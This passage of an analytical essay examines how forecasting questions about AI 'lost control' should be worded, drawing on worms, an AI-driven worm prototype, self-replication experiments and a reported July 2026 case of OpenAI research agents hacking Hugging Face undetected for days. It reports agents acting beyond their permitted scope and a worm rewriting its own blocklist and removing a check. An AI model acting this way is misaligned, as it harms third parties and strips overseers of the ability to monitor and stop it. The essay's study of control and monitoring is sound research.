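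The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts control as lost only if regaining it is extremely costly or impossible, and on the anybody view the incidents fall far short of that standard. The view that counts only what people could do knowingly is harder to apply. After 13 July, Hugging Face knew about the attack but could protect only its own systems, while OpenAI could stop the agents everywhere but did not know about the attack. Somebody could knowingly have stopped them only if the test combines Hugging Face's knowledge with OpenAI's power. That seems too generous, since the two companies were in contact on 17 July and OpenAI took another three days to make the connection.

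The relative view is more informative here because Chin and colleagues break control into sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting. On 27 June, the alarm worked and OpenAI's staff noticed the problem, but they made the poor decision to let the run continue. From 11 to 13 July they did not notice the problem, and on 19 July they noticed, decided and acted, but took more than five hours. These failures need different remedies. Better alarms might have revealed the attack on Hugging Face, but they would have made little difference on 27 June.

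## Writing and resolving a forecasting question on lost control

In July 2026 OpenAI could have switched off its agents at any time, but did not do so for more than a week. Anyone who writes a forecasting question about lost control has to decide beforehand which of these facts matters more, and put that decision into the resolution criteria, the written conditions that determine whether the answer is yes or no. Two questions already on forecasting sites show how much the answer depends on the wording.

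### Fifty devices and no mention of stopping

Metaculus, a website that combines many people's probability estimates, has a series of questions called "AI Warning Signs". One of them, *Will an AI system self-replicate on the open internet*, asks whether an AI system will spread like a computer virus before 2030. *AI Warning Signs*, a companion question on the play-money betting site Manifold, gives the full criteria. The answer is yes if credible sources report that a system based on a large language model, or a similar general model, has copied itself onto at least 50 devices.

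The fine print adds four rules. The copying must not rely on continued human control. The release can be accidental or deliberate. At least one copy must have run and copied itself in turn, so 50 dormant copies from a single source would not count. At least ten of the devices must belong to someone other than the main owner. An outbreak on exactly 50 devices would fail this rule if one company owned 41 of them.

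Metaculus showed no forecasts when the question was new in January 2025. In April 2025, traders on Manifold put the chance at 82%, but the market was small and the estimate predates the experiments of 2026. *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса*, a news report from the Bulgarian outlet 24 Chasa, says Anthropic stated in October 2026 that fully autonomous, self-replicating AI did not yet exist.

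A prototype from the University of Toronto and its partners came fairly close. Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026) describes a worm that runs a small, free language model on the machines it has taken over and uses it to plan an attack on each new one. In 15 week-long trials on an isolated network of 33 machines, the worm spread to about 20 on average. The network was too small to meet the 50-device condition, and none of its machines belonged to outsiders.

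The criteria don't depend on whether or when the worm is stopped. If a researcher halted an AI worm an hour after it reached its fiftieth device, the question would still resolve to yes. An equivalent question about ordinary worms would have resolved to yes for WannaCry on the morning of 12 May 2017, and Marcus Hutchins's registration of the kill-switch domain that afternoon would not have changed the resolution.

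A halt before the fiftieth device is infected can keep the answer at no. Going from one infected device to 50 takes about 5.6 doublings, or 48 seconds at Slammer's early speed and about three and a half hours at Code Red's. An AI worm may be much slower. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), Anthropic's researchers expect such a worm to need days to copy itself. If the number of copies doubled every three days, defenders would have about 17 days to prevent a yes. The question therefore partly measures how fast people respond, although its wording doesn't suggest this.

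### A signal to continue and a signal to stop

The rule about human control excludes any system that relied on "an intentional signal from a human operator" to keep replicating after its release, but it does not exclude a system just because a human could have stopped it.

Suppose one worm makes new copies only if its author sends it a signed message every day, and another copies itself until its author sends a signed message telling it to stop. Both authors can end the spread whenever they like, but only the second worm could count towards the Metaculus question. If both authors lost their signing keys, the first worm would stop spreading within a day, but the second worm's author could no longer stop it.

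The rule is a good test of whether the software spreads independently, but it does not test whether anyone controls it. On the creator view, the woman controls her worm as long as her key works. The same is true on the anybody view, since control by any person is enough. The question can therefore resolve to yes for a worm that is under control on both views.

WannaCry's domain was a signal to stop, because the worm kept spreading unless it got a reply. Gruetzemacher's preferred circuit breaker works more like a signal to continue, because it disconnects the system if the breaker itself fails. Someone who wanted to experiment safely with a self-copying system would probably choose that design, and the rule sensibly keeps such experiments from resolving the question.

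It is less clear how to treat cases where the human contributes almost nothing. Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni*, a Romanian report, describes a hacking campaign in which an AI agent worked through more than 70 sessions in just over two weeks. The operator mostly checked its progress and chose the next objective, and some of his messages amounted to "Continue". Nothing in the report suggests that this agent copied itself. But the question would exclude a similar agent that did copy itself if it paused until its operator typed "Continue", while it would count a worm whose author watched every infection on a screen, ready to stop it.

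Launching a system is different from telling it to continue. Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team, stresses in The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* that a human launches the agent, which can then replicate. The Metaculus question accepts deliberate releases, so a human launch would not disqualify such an agent.

### What counts as a copy

Machines infected by ordinary worms are hard to count, but people mostly agree on what an infected machine is. With AI worms, that definition is uncertain too. In the Toronto prototype, devices too weak to run the language model sent their queries to infected machines with better processors. The weaker devices carried the worm but not the model, and the Metaculus criteria don't specify whether they would count.

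Counting devices can overstate the number of model copies, as one of Anthropic's experiments shows. 24 Chasa reports that researchers ran one model, Gemma 4, across 15 cheap Android boxes that shared the computation. Four such groups would contain 60 devices but only four copies of the model. In another test, in an environment with some protections removed, a larger model called GLM-5.2 put a different model onto all eight target devices in four of five attempts. Because the installed model was different, a strict reader could say that GLM-5.2 had not copied itself.

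Some agents may not need to copy a model to spread. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that a small set of text files defines an agent such as OpenClaw, which relies on a separate language model for its reasoning. The agent can spread by copying only those files, although it then depends more on outside services. A company that supplies the model may be able to stop the copies by closing their accounts. A short definition of "AI system" in the question would have prevented the dispute over whether such agents count, since the phrase is broad enough to include them but the example of copying weights suggests that it means models.

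Another market used a much lower threshold. Manifold's *Will AI spread through malware before 2025?* required a chain of three computers, in which AI software on each one deployed AI software on the next against its owner's will. It also accepted "overwhelming evidence" of such a chain if nobody had observed one directly. It resolved to no in January 2025. Defenders would rarely have time to stop a chain this short, so the answer would depend very little on how well they respond.

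### A question about shutting an AI down

The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts which forecasting questions would best indicate catastrophic risk from AI. Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* reproduces one of the questions they found most informative. It resolves to yes if credible sources report that developers tried to disable or destroy one of their own AI systems that cost at least $5 million to develop, after it showed "power-seeking behavior". The listed behaviours include hacking, taking control of a bank account, taking steps to propagate itself and getting around its developers' attempts to limit it. The estimate on Metaculus' question of the same name was 70% in October 2024, from 12 forecasters, and the estimate on Manifold was 66% in May 2025.

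The criteria require only an attempt to shut down an AI, although the question's title uses the words "will be shut down". The question therefore resolves yes whether the developer succeeds in a minute or fails completely. If the developer never notices the problem, it resolves no, even if the system does great damage.

There is a strong case that OpenAI's response in July 2026 satisfies these criteria. Its agents had hacked another company, and within days OpenAI had shut down all the work it could find involving the models mainly responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* identifies the main one as IM1, an internal research prototype, which almost certainly cost more than $5 million. The main point open to dispute is whether ending a model's runs "disables" it, since the model still exists and the company could restart it.

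Suppose an AI system spreads to other people's devices, and the remaining conditions of both questions hold.

| How the outbreak ends | Self-replication question | Power-seeking question |
|---|---|---|
| The developer stops it at 30 devices | No | Yes |
| The developer stops it at 5,000 devices | Yes | Yes |
| An outsider stops it at 5,000 devices before the developer tries | Yes | No |
| The developer tries to stop it, but neither the developer nor anyone else can | Yes | Yes |

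An outbreak that the developer stopped at 5,000 devices would still get the same answers to both questions as one that nobody could stop. For someone worried about lost control, the difference between these outbreaks is the most important one in the table.

### Two draft questions

Separate questions about the creator and about everyone else would be better. The drafts below separate them, using illustrative thresholds.

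| | Creator draft | Anybody draft |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Software that spreads or acts on other people's computers without anyone directing each step | Software that copies itself from computer to computer |
| Resolves to yes if | The creator has not stopped 90% of the running copies within 72 hours of learning that they are on, or attacking, other people's computers | No party has cut the hourly number of new infections by 90% from its peak within 24 hours of the first recorded infection |
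| Whose actions count | Only the creator's | Anybody's, including the creator's and the owners' |
| What does not count as a halt | Anything an outsider does | A fall that happens because the worm runs out of vulnerable machines |
| How long a halt must last | 30 days | 30 days |
| Evidence | The creator's records, a court's findings, or an analysis showing that the program accepts no orders | Published measurements of infections, with a method that others can check |

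A copy counts as stopped if it no longer spreads or does harm, even if it remains on the machine. A new infection is a copy that has installed itself and can infect others, so a WannaCry copy that reached the kill-switch domain and exited does not count. If the creator is anonymous, the 72 hours start when a major news organisation first reports the outbreak.

Each draft covers a single outbreak. A question about "any outbreak before 2030" would also need a minimum size, because otherwise a small worm that nobody tried to stop would resolve it within days.

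### How the cases resolve

The last column keeps the wording of the anybody draft but shortens its time limit from 24 hours to six.

| Case | Creator draft, 72 hours | Anybody draft, 24 hours | Anybody draft, 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, original version | Yes, as far as anyone knows | Probably no | Yes |
| WannaCry, edited to use another ".com" domain | Yes, as far as anyone knows | Probably no | Unsettled |
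| WannaCry, edited to ignore the check | Yes, as far as anyone knows | Probably yes | Probably yes |
| Morris worm | Yes | Unsettled, leaning yes | Yes |
| Slammer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PlugX worm | Yes, on any plausible starting date | Yes | Yes |
| Hugging Face attack | No | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Under the creator draft, the question resolves yes for every worm, which is the false-alarm problem with the creator view. A forecast on this draft would mostly reflect how likely people think another worm is.

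Under the "anybody" draft, the question probably resolves to no for the original WannaCry, because Hutchins registered its kill-switch domain about six and a half hours after the first request that Cisco recorded. This is uncertain because nobody knows what share of new copies could not reach the domain. The answer also depends on the start time used. Kaspersky saw signs of the worm on 11 May, and if those were real infections, 24 hours may have passed before the registration.

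Shortening the limit to six hours changes that probable no to a yes, because Hutchins had not yet seen a sample by then. The answer for the copies with a new domain remains unsettled, because the published accounts don't show exactly how long they had been spreading before Matt Suiche registered that domain. The shorter limit also settles the Morris worm question as a yes, because the worm was loose by midnight and the first repair to travel widely went out at about 6:00 the next morning, too late to have much effect within six hours.

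The Morris worm is harder to judge with a 24-hour limit, because nobody measured how fast new infections were falling. The question would probably resolve yes, because descriptions of one of the main ways the worm spread only began to circulate that evening. With a limit of a week, it would probably resolve no, since traffic was close to normal by 8 November.

A yes resolution for Slammer depends on the rule about running out of machines to infect, because its new infections had collapsed within ten minutes. PlugX is easier to resolve because, as far as anyone knows, nobody tried to stop it until years after it began to spread.

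The definition of an infection matters as much as any of these thresholds. If every successful break-in counted as an infection, the question would resolve yes for the original WannaCry at 24 hours, because requests to the domain kept rising for about three hours after its registration and never declined in the way the draft requires.

The "anybody" draft does not cover the Hugging Face attack, because the agents did not copy themselves. A writer could extend the draft to cover newly entered machines, but the 24-hour answer would then depend on why so many agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, which nobody has established.

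### "Could have" and "did"

Both drafts are about what people did, whereas control is usually an ability. Metaculus also has a question about ability, *Date of the first AI model capable of autonomous self-replication* (2024). Its three forecasters' combined estimate was 13 May 2026, three weeks before the news of the Toronto worm. The prototype arguably had the capability, since it spread from machine to machine for days, but it did so on a network full of known weaknesses, which arguably proves little about the real Internet. An event on other people's computers would leave less room for this dispute.

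Asking what people did fails to distinguish unwillingness from inability. Sekoia had a delete command for PlugX and chose not to send it, but the anybody draft still resolves yes, as it would for a worm with no delete command. A "could have" version would resolve no for most of the period when the server's address was for sale for $7. It would also require somebody to show that a purchase nobody made would have worked, and that the buyer would have known what to do with the address. The drafts therefore work better as questions than as definitions of control.

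The creator draft also resolves yes when the creator never tried to stop the software. If it required an attempt, only the Morris worm would clearly resolve yes. That version would be closer to the ordinary meaning of "lost control" and would avoid most of the false alarms, but a creator could prevent a yes by doing nothing.

A creator can also avoid a yes by not monitoring its software, because the 72 hours start only when the creator learns of the problem. The Hugging Face attack resolves to no for this reason. OpenAI blocked the whole evaluation on 20 July, a day after its monitoring flagged unusual activity and well within the limit. By then, the attack had been over for a week.

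This flaw in the draft is serious because it rewards poor monitoring. One remedy is to start the 72 hours when the creator learns of the attack or anyone publicly reports it, whichever comes first. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, so the 72 hours would have ended during 19 July, before OpenAI's block was complete. The answer would then probably be yes, unless OpenAI had ended nearly all the runs before the deadline.

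Even this remedy fails if the victim says nothing or never notices. A stricter version would measure time from the first unauthorised action, and would clearly resolve yes for the Hugging Face attack. It would suit a forecaster who thinks control includes knowing what one's software is doing.

### Altered copies and halts that lapse

People disagree about whether an edited copy of a worm is the same worm. If it counts as the same, Hutchins's halt looks less complete with each variant that ignores the domain. Otherwise, a creator or an outsider can claim success even while a nearly identical program takes over. Under the anybody draft, this choice doesn't change the 24-hour result for the original WannaCry, because the first known variant appeared more than 42 hours after the outbreak began, but it does affect whether the halt lasted 30 days. Copies without a working domain check eventually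 spread widely, but nobody measured how far they had spread in the first month.

The simplest rule is to treat a version that a person has edited as new software and time it separately. The outsider then gets credit for stopping the software that existed at the time, and the variant's author is responsible for the variant.

When a program edits itself, however, the changed copies should still count as part of the original outbreak. The Toronto worm found a list of blocked addresses in its own source code and rewrote it, though nobody had told it to. When a faulty check crashed its copies on some machines, it removed the check and tried again. Such a worm might also remove a kill switch, and its creator would then have lost a way to stop it, even though the copies were now different software.

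Anthropic's experiments suggest that later generations of copies could behave differently from earlier ones even if no one changes the model or its code. According to 24 Chasa, success on the tasks rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when the researchers gave new copies records of what earlier copies had done.

The 30-day rule is meant to exclude temporary halts, but the choice of 30 days is fairly arbitrary. Code Red's pause in July 2001 lasted 12 days, so it would not meet the rule. Emotet's removal would, although its operators were infecting new computers about ten months after police took its servers. A one-year rule would catch Emotet's return but would keep every question open for a year after the outbreak. A writer who wants quick answers can keep the 30 days and ask separately whether the software will come back.

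A question should also state whether a halt counts if somebody has to maintain it. WannaCry's domain stayed up for the whole 30 days, but only because people defended it against floods of traffic. Such a halt counts under the drafts, because their criterion is whether the spread stayed down, regardless of how much work that took.

### Creators nobody can find

The creator draft would be hard to resolve if it required knowing who the creator is and when he learned of the outbreak. Slammer's author, for example, remains unknown. The draft therefore measures time from the first major news report and accepts proof from the code that the worm didn't respond to commands. WannaCry's creators may have had a private way to stop it, but the question is about what people did, and they evidently didn't use one.

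A more cautious writer might annul the question whenever nobody has reliably identified the creator. That rule would exclude Slammer, and it would have left WannaCry unresolved for seven months, until the United States attributed it to North Korea. It would also exclude many of the cases that forecasters worry about, because criminals rarely identify themselves.

With AI worms, people may disagree about who the creator is even if they know everyone involved. The Toronto researchers built their prototype around someone else's free language model. If a criminal did the same, the model's developer could not recall it, and it would seem odd to ask whether the developer had tried. The drafts should treat the person who built and released the worm as its creator, just as people regard Slammer's author as its creator, rather than Microsoft, whose database software it ran on. A model that escapes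 from its developer's own systems is different, because the developer both made it and was running it.

### Who decides

Forecasters have reason to care who interprets the resolution criteria. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) complains that forecasting platforms are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". Exact thresholds reduce this problem but cannot cover every case. The people who wrote the 50-device rule in 2024 or 2025 had little reason to think about one model running on 15 television boxes.

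A question can deal with surprises by relying on somebody's judgement. Manifold's *When will an AI first replicate onto new hardware against user intent?* resolves when its author sees evidence that is "compelling (to me)". This is honest and quick, but forecasters then have to predict the author's judgement as well as events. The title also needed a note explaining that "user" means the owner of the new hardware, not the AI's original user.

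Metaculus relies on "credible sources", which can also mislead. After a series of technology failures in November 2026, the US Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that an unnamed contact suspected superintelligence. IBTimes UK reports that he was also 98% certain the failures were not cyberattacks, and that investigations pointed to ordinary technical faults. A careless reader could still cite him, a cabinet member, as a credible source for an AI attack. The criteria should require a source to have examined evidence, not just repeated a suspicion.

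With AI companies, the bigger difficulty is that they usually hold the best evidence. Papernot told AFP that outsiders learn only what developers are willing to release, and he wants developers to be required to report security incidents. Under the creator draft, the date a developer learned of an attack may be settled by its own account, and an early date can count against the developer.

A panel can help if its members answer narrow questions, such as when the creator's staff first had evidence of the attack, or whether new infections had fallen by 90%. If the panel instead decides whether "control was lost", its members will bring back the disagreement that the criteria were supposed to remove. The question writer should name the panel before forecasting begins, bar its members from betting on the outcome, and require them to publish their reasons.

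The panel must also be allowed to rule that the evidence does not settle the answer. For the Morris worm at 24 hours, three sensible people could split two to one, and a majority vote would give a confident yes even though a measurement is missing. It is fairer to annul the question and return the forecasters' stakes. But the question writer should then state how strong the evidence must be to resolve the question, or panels will be tempted to annul controversial cases too.
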